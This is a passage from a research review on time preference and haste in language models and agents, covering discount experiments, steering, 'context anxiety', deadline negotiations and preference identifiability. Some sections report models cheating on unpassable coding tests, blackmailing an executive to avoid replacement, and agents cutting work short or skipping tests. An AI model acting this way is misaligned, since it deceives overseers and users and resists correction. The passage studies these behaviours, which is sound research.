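| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

At horizons of 1 to 5 years, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version that answers without a separate reasoning stage, nearly always chose whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the options at the 2-year horizon, its choice changed every time. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues do in their general method, makes a model like this look indifferent between the two sums.

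Only large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose correctly at least 95% of the time at these three horizons. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models used a crude rule of taking the earlier sum if the horizon was under ten years. But the larger sum arrives at ten years, so a model that worked out which payment would arrive in time would also change its answer at that point. Better evidence of a shortcut is that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to choose according to the order of the options at horizons of 20 to 50 years, when both payments would arrive in time. Varying the date of the later payment would test for a shortcut more directly.

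Most of the 960 prompts test whether a model follows a deadline, not how patient it is. The prompts without a horizon come closer to measuring patience, but choosing the later reward in them doesn't require much of it. Giving up $20,000 in 6 months for $100,000 in 10 years returns about 18% a year. Anyone who could not earn that much elsewhere should wait, even if somewhat impatient.

The order of the options also distorted some of these answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later sum 100% of the time when it came second but only 23% when it came first, so its overall rate of 62% is weak evidence of a moderate preference for waiting. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were much less sensitive to the order. GPT-5.4 also responded to the amount, choosing the later sum 62.5% of the time at $100,000 and every time at $300,000 or more.

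### Instructions, roles and written reasoning

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested whether a prompt could change a model's choices. They gave 12 models lists of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in 4 weeks. The models had to reply with the number of the first choice in which they would take the later payment. From that number the researchers calculated a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95.

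One prompt told the model to be future-oriented and another to be present-oriented. A model that followed both perfectly would change its discount factor by 0.33, the full range. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and xAI's Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, came close. GPT-4o moved in the wrong direction, discounting more steeply when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while the answers of GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B varied widely even for the same question.

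The other ten prompts gave the models a role, a place or a situation, or told them to think step by step. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini became more patient when given the role of finance minister and less patient when given a disaster scenario. Telling a model that it lived in Iran, the United States or Europe made no clear difference for any of the twelve models.

The two models also gave patient answers when told to act as an AI. Mazyaki and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models had internalised a future orientation for themselves. The evidence for that is weak, because the same models answered patiently as finance ministers and may have just known how people expect an AI to choose. Following both instructions shows that a model understands which choice is patient, but it doesn't show which choice the model would favour without instructions.

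The format also hides inconsistency. A model that replies "5" has not chosen between the two payments on any of the eight questions, so nobody can check whether it would take the sooner payment on questions 1 to 4 and the later one on questions 5 to 8.

Reasoning before answering did not make choices consistent either. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to explain its choice first, the number of questions on which it switched fell from 26 to 10, because it kept taking the immediate money. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week. Earlier in the same search, when the later sum was $85, it had mentioned inflation as a reason not to wait. For Qwen3-8B, explaining first raised the number of switches from 8 to 12.

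Playing a heroin patient had opposite effects on the two models when they explained their choices. Qwen3-4B nearly always chose the immediate payment. Qwen3-8B chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 original questions, sometimes explaining that waiting would help its recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. The real patients in Kirby's study were more impatient than the controls, so Qwen3-8B seems to have followed what people write about recovery and self-control rather than how patients choose.

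A model's explanation may not match its answer. In one case, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose the later payment. In another, it gave almost the same argument for taking the immediate money whether the later sum was $924 or $925, but chose to wait only for the $925.

The studies conflict in large part because they used different sums, delays and answer formats. Even two sizes of the same model can react to reasoning in opposite ways. A single discount rate for "language models" in general would therefore mean little. An estimate for one model is more convincing if it stays about the same when researchers reverse the options, reword the question and use another method of measurement.

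### Finding and changing the preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the source of these choices inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model processes text through 36 layers, each of which changes a set of internal numbers called activations. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from other parts of the text, and a feed-forward network (or MLP) transforms the result.

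They first trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations, to distinguish short-term from long-term answers that did not mention time. In one pair, an organisation's focus was either "firefighting and troubleshooting" or "culture-building and capability development". Accuracy on new examples was about 80% at the first layer and peaked at 99.2% at layer 26. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels did no better than chance.

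A probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. To test that, the researchers used activation patching:

1. They ran the model on two similar investment prompts that led to different preferences between the options.
2. They copied the activations of one component from one run into the other.
3. They measured how far this moved the model's preference towards the choice it had made in the first run.

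Across 71 pairs of prompts, the largest effects came from attention in layers 21 and 24 and the feed-forward networks in layers 31 and 35. These results, together with the probes and two gradient-based estimates, pointed to layers 17 to 35.

That region covers more than half of the network, and it also carries unrelated information. Probes there detected with about 95% accuracy whether a chain of mathematical reasoning contained an earlier error. The result may also be less clear in larger models. Patching the most important attention layer restored about 90% of the difference between the two runs in the smallest Qwen3 models, but only about 20% to 30% in models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

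The researchers then tried steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the activations while the model runs. They took the pattern from the probe at layer 26 and varied its strength and the layer where they added it. The best setting, at layer 22, multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Adding the pattern at layer 26 had much less effect, even though the probe was most accurate there.

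Steering also changed longer answers to 13 open questions, such as what a team should focus on during a major organisational challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from −10 (short-term) to 10 (long-term). At layer 22 and the same strength, steering towards the long term raised the average rating by 2.2 points, and steering towards the short term lowered it by 4.0. Slightly stronger steering made the text incoherent.

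This is good evidence that the pattern influences the model's answers, but weaker evidence that it represents a discount rate. The examples used to find the pattern contrast troubleshooting with building capability, so it might capture a strategic style of writing. When steered towards the long term, the model wrote about resilience and shared purpose. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern may include features that merely accompany time preference, and they call the steering results suggestive.

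### What a choice about hypothetical money can show

A language model choosing between $31 today and $620 next week neither receives the money nor waits for it. It can process the words "in ten years" as quickly as "today". Economists also ask people about hypothetical sums, but people have earned money, spent it and waited for it, so they can judge what the offer would mean for them. A model has no rent to pay, so when Qwen3-4B's answer cites a need for money to cover immediate expenses, the model is more likely to be repeating a human reason than reporting its own.

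A model that imitates human writing may not match human choices, because people often write that saving is wise and then spend the money. A model that learned from their advice could look more patient than they are, as the models did on the questionnaire, while one that imitated their excuses could look less patient. Neither result would show what the model chooses when its own actions have consequences.

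The best reason to take the answers seriously is that larger models' preferences are largely consistent. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare pairs from a set of 500 possible outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When such models answered open-ended questions, they named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the rankings don't depend only on the form of the question. But the open-ended questions were also hypothetical, so this does not show that a ranking guides what an agent does in a task.

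The choices still matter when a model gives financial advice or invests for someone. A model that changes its answer when the order of the options is swapped is unreliable for those uses, whether or not it has a preference of its own.

They are much less useful for explaining why an agent rushes its work. The highest rate at which either Qwen model switched on any question was 1.249 per day, in the role of a heroin patient. That rate would reduce a reward's value by only about 5% in an hour, far less than the 16% needed to justify skipping the tests in the payments example. If an agent skips them anyway, researchers will have to look for the reason in its behavior during the task.

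## How AI agents behave under deadlines and limited budgets

AI agents misjudge limits in both directions. Some cut their work short to stay within a limit that is still far away, and others keep going until they miss a deadline they could have met.

### "Context anxiety" in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A language model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains that the window has to hold the whole conversation so far, the latest message and the model's reply, including any reasoning it writes out first. A coding agent also fills the window with the files it reads and the output of its commands. Once the window is full, the agent can't continue unless its harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools, removes or shortens some earlier text.

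Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, tracks how many tokens it has left. Anthropic presented this as a way to manage long tasks better. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that, as a side effect, the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even if it had plenty of room. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

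The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. To stop the model from finishing early, Cognition first tried instructions. A prompt at the start of the conversation was not enough, so the developers put reminders at both the beginning and the end.

Cognition also stopped the shortcuts by switching on a trial version of the model with a million-token window, while capping Devin's use at 200,000 tokens. After using 150,000 tokens, the agent would appear to have 850,000 left, instead of the 50,000 it would have with the ordinary 200,000-token window. The cap would allow it only 50,000 more in either case.

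The remedy changed the model's information about how much room it had, without changing how much Devin could use. This suggests that a mistaken belief about the budget caused the haste, since a general preference for finishing sooner should have produced shortcuts with the larger window too. But the remedy does not show why a low estimate led to shortcuts. The model may have reasoned that a rough result is better than an unfinished one, or training may have taught it to wrap up whenever its estimate is low. Cognition suspected that training played a part, because the model ran many commands in parallel early on and became more cautious as the window filled.

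These are a developer's observations, not results from a controlled study. Cognition did not publish how many runs it did or how often the model took shortcuts with each context window. It also changed its prompts, so a reader can't tell how much each remedy contributed.

Anthropic has described the same behaviour in Sonnet 4.5. It warns developers that the model may try to wrap up work near its context limit, and advises them to tell the model if their harness shortens or saves the context. In Anthropic's own tests, compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, did not solve the problem. Anthropic's developers had to clear the context window completely and give a fresh agent a written account of the work so far.

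The failure of compaction is a little hard to explain by a mistaken belief, because compaction also frees up room. The model may not have corrected its estimate of the remaining room afterwards, or something in the summary may have prompted it to keep hurrying. Anthropic's account does not establish which of these happened.

A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, did not finish early when Anthropic ran it in the same harness, and clearing the context window no longer served any purpose. Anthropic gave no rates for this comparison either, and one model's behaviour is weak evidence about its successors. Cognition's test may also be difficult to repeat on Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic now lists that model with a window of only 200,000 tokens.

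### Signs of desperation when tokens run low

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked inside Sonnet 4.5 for states that might affect its work under pressure. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions, and recorded its activations as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average across all emotions. They call the resulting pattern an emotion vector.

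The "desperate" vector makes the model more likely to write words such as "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", so it may represent urgency as well as despair. In one coding session, this vector became more active and the "happy" vector became less active when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. This is a single session, and it does not show that the "desperate" vector changed the model's work.

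Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model on a different set of tasks, seven programming problems with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they weakened the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they strengthened it. Strengthening the "calm" vector reduced cheating from about 65% to 10%.

One of the tasks was to add up a list of numbers faster than ordinary code can. The model cheated in 30% of runs without steering and in every run with a stronger "desperate" vector. In one of the steered runs, it noticed that the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced and used a formula that works only for such lists. Its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation, so developers cannot rule out the vector's influence by reading what an agent writes.

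Sofroniew and colleagues also steered an earlier version of the model in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The blackmail rate rose from 22% to 72% when they strengthened the "desperate" vector and fell to 0% when they weakened it.

These results suggest that context anxiety may occur because a low token budget activates the "desperate" vector, which then makes shortcuts more likely. The evidence for the first step comes from one session, and for the second from tasks without a token budget. A direct test would be to weaken the vector in an agent running low on tokens and measure whether it still finishes early. Even a positive result would leave open whether the model has feelings, as Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) points out.

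The blog post *Does Claude get desperate when it’s running out of tokens?* (2026) describes an informal experiment prompted by this research. The experiment used 250 requests to Sonnet 4.5, covering five tasks such as fixing three bugs or renaming functions across 13 files. Under several kinds of pressure, 20% to 44% of the answers were wrong or incomplete but contained no apology or other sign of stress, compared with none under normal conditions.

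The highest figure comes from a hidden cap of 250 tokens. The model wrote answers of normal length, and the cap cut off 82% of them. These failures are not evidence of desperation, because the model had no way of knowing about the cap.

In some requests, the model was also told that it had about 500 tokens left, though the limit was not enforced. It answered all 50 of these requests correctly. On a task that asked for a plan followed by code, the plan became about 35% shorter relative to the code, with no loss of accuracy.

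Without a cap, the model failed on only one task, writing three functions and their tests from a description. It succeeded in 10% of runs after 15 earlier exchanges about programming and in none after 25. It sometimes described the tests in prose instead of writing the runnable code the task required. A shortage of tokens probably wasn't the cause, because 150,000 tokens of unrelated text did not reduce accuracy on any task. The model may instead have copied the style of the earlier exchanges, which the author had written in advance as questions and answers.

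The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that Sonnet 4.5 does worse work because it knows it has few tokens left. It does not refute Cognition's report, since each task needed only one reply, while Devin might have to work for hours. It also used few runs and scored answers by searching for expected patterns of text, so a cut-off answer could count as correct if it contained them.

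### Missing deadlines that leave enough time

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) reports the opposite problem. Two copies of a model negotiated a job contract, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. The terms included salary, a signing bonus and vacation days. Each agent had a private table of how much every option was worth to it, and some contracts were better for both sides than others.

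The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree. Each message used up the time a person would need to say it at 150 words a minute, and the agents were told this rule. In the basic version, they were given the time limit once, at the start. In another version, every message came with a countdown, such as "137 seconds left".

The main tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time. The agents closed a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) when they learned the time limit only at the start, and in 97 of 300 (32%) when they also had a countdown. When the limit was five to nine messages instead of a length of time, they closed a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations.

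The agents had enough time to do much better under the time limits. Their messages averaged 93 words, which take about 37 seconds to say, so even 240 seconds allowed about six messages. With a limit of five messages, 99% of the negotiations ended in a deal. The comparison is not exact, because agents with a message limit don't have to estimate time or keep messages short, but it shows they could negotiate well enough to agree quickly.

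The countdown hardly changed the offers. Opening offers were worth about 20,000 points to the two sides combined, with or without it. But the odds that the agents accepted an offer of a given value were more than six times higher with the countdown. Even a patient agent would have reason to accept a good offer before its last chance, so rejecting one shortly before a deadline isn't necessarily a sign of patience. The countdown changed what the agents knew about the time without changing what a deal was worth to them.

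The simulated speaking speed does not explain the result. When Sehgal and colleagues removed it and shortened the time limits, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 1% to 84% at the 30-second limit. With limits of 120 seconds or more, nearly every negotiation succeeded in both versions.

Other models varied widely. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers, closed 45% of deals without the countdown and 72% with it. GPT-5 closed no more than about 3% either way. It wrote around 1,800 tokens of reasoning per message and sent only two or three messages per negotiation, so it had little chance to bargain before time ran out.

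Sonnet 4.5, the model that hurried in Devin, closed at most 4% of deals even with the countdown. Sehgal and colleagues suspect that it was poor at this negotiation, which would hide any effect of time. The result therefore may not mean that the model hurries when tokens are limited but not when time is.

The countdown's benefit is also less certain outside the main setting. It was statistically significant in only five of ten comparisons across models and settings. In a harder negotiation, the countdown raised the share of deals from 0% to between 3% and 5% at the longer time limits and made no difference at the shorter ones. The study had no human participants, so it does not show whether people would do better with a deadline they heard only once.

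### Estimating and controlling running time

Wang and colleagues asked models which answer had taken longer to generate. When they added token counts to the test, the models were right 93% to 100% of the time. But when timestamps contradicted the counts, the counts misled the smaller models. The two smallest were right only 13% and 16% of the time, compared with 94% and 99% for the two reasoning models.

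Wang and colleagues also told models that the user was in a hurry. Answers to 2,017 questions in three sets became 5% to 11% shorter on average, depending on the set, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. This does not count as urgency as defined at the start, because the models did not give up quality to answer faster. The models may have learned that people who ask for a quick answer want a brief one, and may not have estimated time.

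In a third experiment, the models had to find a bomb on a grid before it went off. Their reasoning used up time, for example 5 seconds per 500 tokens, and at each step they were shown how much was left. QwQ-32B and Llama-3.3-70B wrote less per step as time ran out. Qwen-2.5-72B, which already wrote little, hardly changed. A model can therefore adjust its pace when it is shown how much time is left, but these are all open models from 2024 and 2025.

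*AgentTime* tested newer commercial agents on longer work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave each agent 222 tasks and, in separate runs, asked it to work on each task for three different lengths of time. They also asked the agents to forecast how long the tasks would take, and compared the forecasts with the time taken in runs where no duration was requested.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
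|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended within 5% of the requested time | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer | 12.1 times | 5.0 times | 1.9 times |
| Forecasts that were too high | 66% | 83% | 63% |
| Typical factor by which forecasts missed | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

When asked to work for the shortest periods, Fable overran 79% of the time, typically taking 1.8 times as long as requested. When asked to work for the longest, it stopped early 89% of the time, typically after less than a third of the period. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko conclude that it mostly takes as long as the task needs, regardless of the time requested. Someone who tested only long periods could easily mistake this for a preference for finishing sooner.

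The difference between Fable and Astra comes mainly from the models. The researchers swapped the harnesses, running Fable in OpenAI's Codex and Astra in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Astra still followed the requested times much more closely.

An agent can keep to a schedule without using the time well. Near the end of 49 on-time runs on agentic tasks, Astra was still doing useful work in 11, rechecking earlier work in 24 and sleeping until the time was up in 14. Stopping early can also lower an agent's score. Fable scored 36% on one computer-use task when asked to work for 15 minutes, and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

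An agent can also rush because it overestimates how long its work will take. All three agents in the study had a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median running times were between 6 and 13 minutes. Sol overestimated by a factor of about three on average. Suppose the payments agent knows it has 25 minutes left, and its tests would take 15. If it makes the same error as Sol, it will expect the tests to take 45 minutes and submit without running them. The forecasts in the study covered whole tasks, so an agent's estimate for a single test run could be more or less accurate.

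### What an agent needs before its timing shows a preference

An agent's speed is good evidence of a preference only if the agent tracks the time or tokens it has used, knows the limit, and uses both to plan its work. An agent that does not do all three may still have a preference, but an observer cannot infer it from when the agent stops.

Sehgal and colleagues also found that accurate information about time is not always enough to get agents to close a deal before a deadline. In one version of the experiment, they replaced the countdown with a remark on every turn that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency, without saying how much time was left. GPT-5.1 agents closed more deals with this remark than with the countdown. The countdown gave them more precise information, but they often failed to conclude that they should accept an offer.

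In May 2026, the researchers tested two other changes, each with new comparison groups. One repeated the original time limit on every turn, without saying how much time was left. The other told the agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each action. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Change | Model | Limit stated once | With the change | With a countdown |
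|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the limit | GPT-4.1 | 40% | 47% | 68% |
| Repeating the limit | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 7% | 23% |
| Repeating the limit | GPT-5-mini | 19% | 16% | 28% |
| Estimating the time | GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| Estimating the time | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| Estimating the time | GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

Repeating the limit helped only a little or not at all, so forgetting it was not the agents' main problem. GPT-5.1 did much better when told to estimate the time, and even outperformed agents that were given a countdown. It could already track time well enough to close more deals, but it did not do so reliably unless told to. A separate test of its ability to estimate time would not have shown this failure.

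The same instruction made GPT-5-mini slightly worse. The difference was much larger without the simulated speaking delay. In that setting, it closed 21%, 52% and 60% of deals at the three limits when told to estimate the time, compared with 95% to 98% when it was only told the limit at the start. Asking an agent to pay attention to time can therefore interfere with its task.

Sonnet 4.5 had a different weakness in Devin. It tracked its tokens and acted on its estimate, but the estimate was wrong. In many cases, finishing early would have been sensible if the context window really had been nearly full, so its early finishes are little evidence of whether it would choose to hurry when it knew it had room.

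Fable's early stopping is a somewhat better candidate for a learned preference. The request told it how long to work, and it could check a clock. When asked to work 16 times as long, it worked about eight times as long on open-ended tasks, where there was always more to do, and about 1.6 times as long on the others. So it can partly adjust its working time to a request, but it usually stops when it considers the task finished. This could be a preference for stopping at that point, or a judgement that more work would not help. That judgement would have been correct for most tasks, since more time rarely raised the score.

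## Why observed haste does not reveal its cause

Suppose three agents can each take a reward of 10 now or 12 after five steps. All three take the 10, but for different reasons.

- Agent A discounts the future, because its developers trained it with γ = 0.95. The later reward is worth 12 × 0.95⁵ to it, or about 9.3.
- Agent B does not discount. It correctly expects a 5% chance at each step of losing the later reward, so waiting has an expected value of about 9.3.
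- Agent C's training included no discounting, and it faces no such risk. It picked up a habit of taking whichever reward comes first.

An observer who sees only these choices cannot tell the agents apart. Offering A and B other rewards and delays would not distinguish them, because both multiply a reward t steps away by 0.95ᵗ. A later reward of 13 might distinguish Agent C, since A and B would value it at 10.06 and wait for it, while C might take the earlier reward out of habit. But if C's habit came from imitating agents like A, it might wait for the 13 as well.

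But the agents need different remedies. Training with a higher discount factor might make Agent A wait, but it would not remove the risk Agent B faces.

An agent's preferences are identifiable if only one set of preferences is consistent with its behaviour. Researchers in machine learning and economics have proved that preferences usually aren't identifiable unless the observer knows or assumes something more.

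### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward and the system learns a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the method's largest real-world application. Researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

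When the goal is to recommend routes, it matters little whether another reward would explain the trips equally well, as long as the routes are good. But someone who wants to know why an agent hurries needs the right explanation.

To work backwards from behaviour, the observer has to assume how the agent chooses. A common assumption is that it is noisily rational, which means that it picks better actions more often but not always:

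P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, and β controls how reliably the agent picks the best action. With β = 1, Agent A would take the 10 about 67% of the time.

An observer who knew β could infer from the 67% that the values of the two options differ by about 0.7. If the agent values the early reward at 10, it must value waiting at 9.3. But the observer can't tell what produces the 9.3. The agent might value the later reward at 12 and have a γ of 0.95, value it at 15.7 and have a γ of 0.9, or value it at 9.3 and not discount.

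Rawat and Rust explain the general problem by counting unknowns. In an environment with 10 states and 3 actions, the choice probabilities supply 20 independent numbers. From these, the observer would have to work out 30 rewards, the discount factor and 270 probabilities for what the agent expects each action to lead to.

A reward equal to the logarithm of each choice's probability always fits perfectly. For Agent A, this gives −0.40 for taking the 10 and −1.11 for waiting. It amounts to claiming that the agent likes doing whatever it does. Rawat and Rust warn that such a reward can lead to wrong predictions when the environment changes. If the 12 arrived after one step instead of five, this reward would still imply a 67% chance of taking the 10, although Agent A would actually take it about 20% of the time.

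### Agents that do not discount exponentially

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, but people tend to discount hyperbolically, and some language models' answers about money follow the same pattern. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) works out what an observer can learn about such agents.

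They first had to decide how an agent behaves when its preferences reverse. In their example, an agent can join a gym (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefit (30). It can also go home at either of the first two steps, for a reward of 0. A reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t).

At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it is better than going home. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better. Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways of dealing with this:

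- A resolute agent keeps to its original plan, so it joins and exercises.
- A naive agent makes the same plan but reconsiders at every step, so it joins and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it never joins.

The same preferences produce three different behaviours, so an observer has to know or assume what kind of agent they are watching before inferring its reward.

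#### What the observer can recover

For noisily rational versions of the naive and sophisticated agents, Skalse and Abate prove exactly how much behaviour reveals. Two reward functions lead to the same behaviour if and only if, in each state, they shift the value of every action by the same amount:

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

This generalises the reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The observer can learn how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how good the state itself is. Skalse and Abate leave the exact answer for resolute agents open, because a resolute agent's choice in a state can depend on how long it took to get there.

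#### What the observer cannot recover

The remaining ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants to predict the same agent in the same environment, but it matters if they want to know what the agent's reward would favour under a different discount function, such as one with no discounting.

The difficulty arises even for Agent A, whose discounting is exponential. Suppose the observer knows the agent's discount factor is 0.95. The agent's choices fit a reward of 12 for collecting the later prize just as well as a reward of 9.3 for choosing to wait, with nothing at the end. Without discounting, an agent with the reward of 12 should wait, while one with the reward of 9.3 should take the 10.

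Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in nearly every environment. If the observed agent and the new policy give different weights to a reward one step away, every reward function has an alternative that explains the observed behaviour equally well but leads to a different policy under the new discounting. This only requires that the agent's actions affect the probability of reaching at least one state. If the weights agree at one step but differ later, as 1/(1 + 0.25t) and 0.8ᵗ do, the problem still arises in some environments. These results hold for all three kinds of agent.

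The proofs assume finitely many states and actions and a maximum episode length. They also assume the observer has unlimited data and exact knowledge of the environment, the discount function and the noise in the agent's choices. A real observer would usually know less, which makes the ambiguity worse.

The proofs show that a misleading reward exists, but not that an algorithm would select it. An observer who knew that choosing to wait earns no reward by itself could rule out the alternative explanation of Agent A.

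Skalse and Abate take the agent's discount function as given. An observer would have to infer that function to tell whether Agent A discounts at all, and economists have studied this problem for decades.

### Estimating a discount factor from choices

Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to study people who repeatedly choose among a few options when each choice affects later ones. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) starts from a negative result that it credits to John Rust (1994) and to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). For any discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1, a researcher can find utilities that explain the observed choices perfectly. This holds even if the researcher knows how likely each choice is to lead to each future state and assumes that the people know this too.

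An agent that keeps submitting early could have a discount factor γ of 0.5, or it could have a γ of 0.999 and dislike running tests. Many economists assume a plausible value for γ, such as 0.95.

#### Exclusion restrictions

To estimate the discount factor, a researcher can look for something that changes what an agent can expect in the future but not what it gets now. The assumption that the present payoff stays the same is called an exclusion restriction. If the agent then chooses differently, the future must matter to it.

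Abbring and Daljord give an example from Medicare Part D, the American public insurance for prescription drugs. In the data they describe, patients paid 25% of their drug costs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, then the full cost until the total reached $5,726. The exclusion restriction is that a prescription has the same immediate value to a patient at two levels of spending below $2,510. A patient who ignored the future would buy it equally readily at both levels, while one who looked ahead would start to cut back as spending approached $2,510.

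The restriction may be wrong, because a patient who has already spent $2,400 may be sicker than before and need the drug more, which could hide some of the cutting back.

Even a correct exclusion restriction may leave more than one possible discount factor. Abbring and Daljord show that the change in behaviour has the form

c₀γ + c₁γ² + c₂γ³ + …

where the researcher can calculate the coefficients from the data. In one of their examples, c₀ is 0.129 and the later coefficients are negative, so the predicted change first rises with γ and then falls. The observed change of 0.04 fits a γ of either 0.34 or 0.95. A short-sighted agent with a lot at stake in the next period can respond in the same way as a patient agent with less at stake.

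Abbring and Daljord prove that the discount factor has a finite set of possible values if the researcher can rule out values very close to 1. Only one value remains for some problems, including optimal stopping problems, in which the agent decides when to end a process. The payments agent faces such a problem when it chooses between further testing and submission. Researchers could in theory determine its discount factor with one suitable exclusion restriction, but they would also have to know how the value of submitting varies with the state of the repair.

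The data can also contradict an exclusion restriction, because sometimes no discount factor fits both. This makes the restricted model easier to test than the unrestricted one, which can fit any pattern of choices.

#### Further assumptions behind the estimates

Many applied studies report a single discount factor because the researchers assume more than an exclusion restriction. For example, they also assume a particular formula for the payoffs, according to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021). The result also depends on the pattern of noise they assume in the choices, and Abbring and Daljord report that every discount factor becomes possible again if the researcher assumes almost nothing about that noise.

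An agent that gives extra weight to the present is harder to analyse because its discounting depends on two numbers. It weights a reward t steps away by bγᵗ, with b below 1. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses two exclusion restrictions for this case. Choices one period before the end reveal only the product bγ. A product of 0.72 could mean that b is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, or the reverse. The other restriction adds choices from a period earlier, when rewards two periods away also count.

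Even a correct estimate of the discount factor might not reveal why an agent hurries. A researcher whose model left out the risk of losing the reward would estimate Agent B's γ at 0.95, while one whose model included that risk would estimate a value close to 1. Both would be observing the same behaviour, so the estimate depends on what the researcher knows about the agent's situation and beliefs.

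### Beliefs that look like impatience

Agent B is right about the risk, but it would make the same choice if it were wrong. Other beliefs can have a similar effect. Tannira and Bettencourt point out that slower reward growth looks exactly like faster discounting, because the waiting rule depends only on the difference between the two rates.

In the three-agent example, the reward grows from 10 to 12 over five steps, or about 3.6% a step, and Agent A's discount rate is about 5.1%. An agent that did not discount but expected the reward to shrink by about 1.5% a step would make the same choice.

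At γ = 0.99, the payments agent submits at once because testing first is worth 0.78 and submitting is worth 0.80. Without discounting, it would do the same if it wrongly expected its corrections to introduce new faults and leave the repair only 78% likely to be correct. The developers would then need to correct the agent's belief, not its time preference.

Measured discount rates combine how people discount with how they expect rewards to change. Tannira and Bettencourt suggest that this may help explain why the rates are poor predictors of behaviour outside the laboratory.

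The same ambiguity arises when an agent has to decide whether to gather information. Suppose that a safe option pays F at every step, while an untried option pays either 1 at every step or nothing, and a single try reveals which. If the agent thinks that the untried option is good with probability ψ, it should try it when

F < ψ/(1 − γ + γψ)

An agent with ψ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 should choose the untried option if the safe option's reward is below about 0.53, and so should an agent with ψ = 0.3 and γ = 0.62. The second agent is less patient but expects more from the untried option, so the two make the same choices. Running a test also gathers information, so an agent that skips its tests may be impatient or may just expect them to pass.

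### Preferences or mistakes

All these explanations assume that the agent chooses sensibly, or nearly so, given its preferences and beliefs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It divides an agent into a reward and a planner. The planner is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour.

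They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour regardless. For an agent that always takes the sooner reward, the possibilities include the following:

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To take the sooner reward | Picks the best action |
| Nothing | Takes the sooner reward regardless |
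| To avoid taking the sooner reward | Picks the worst action |

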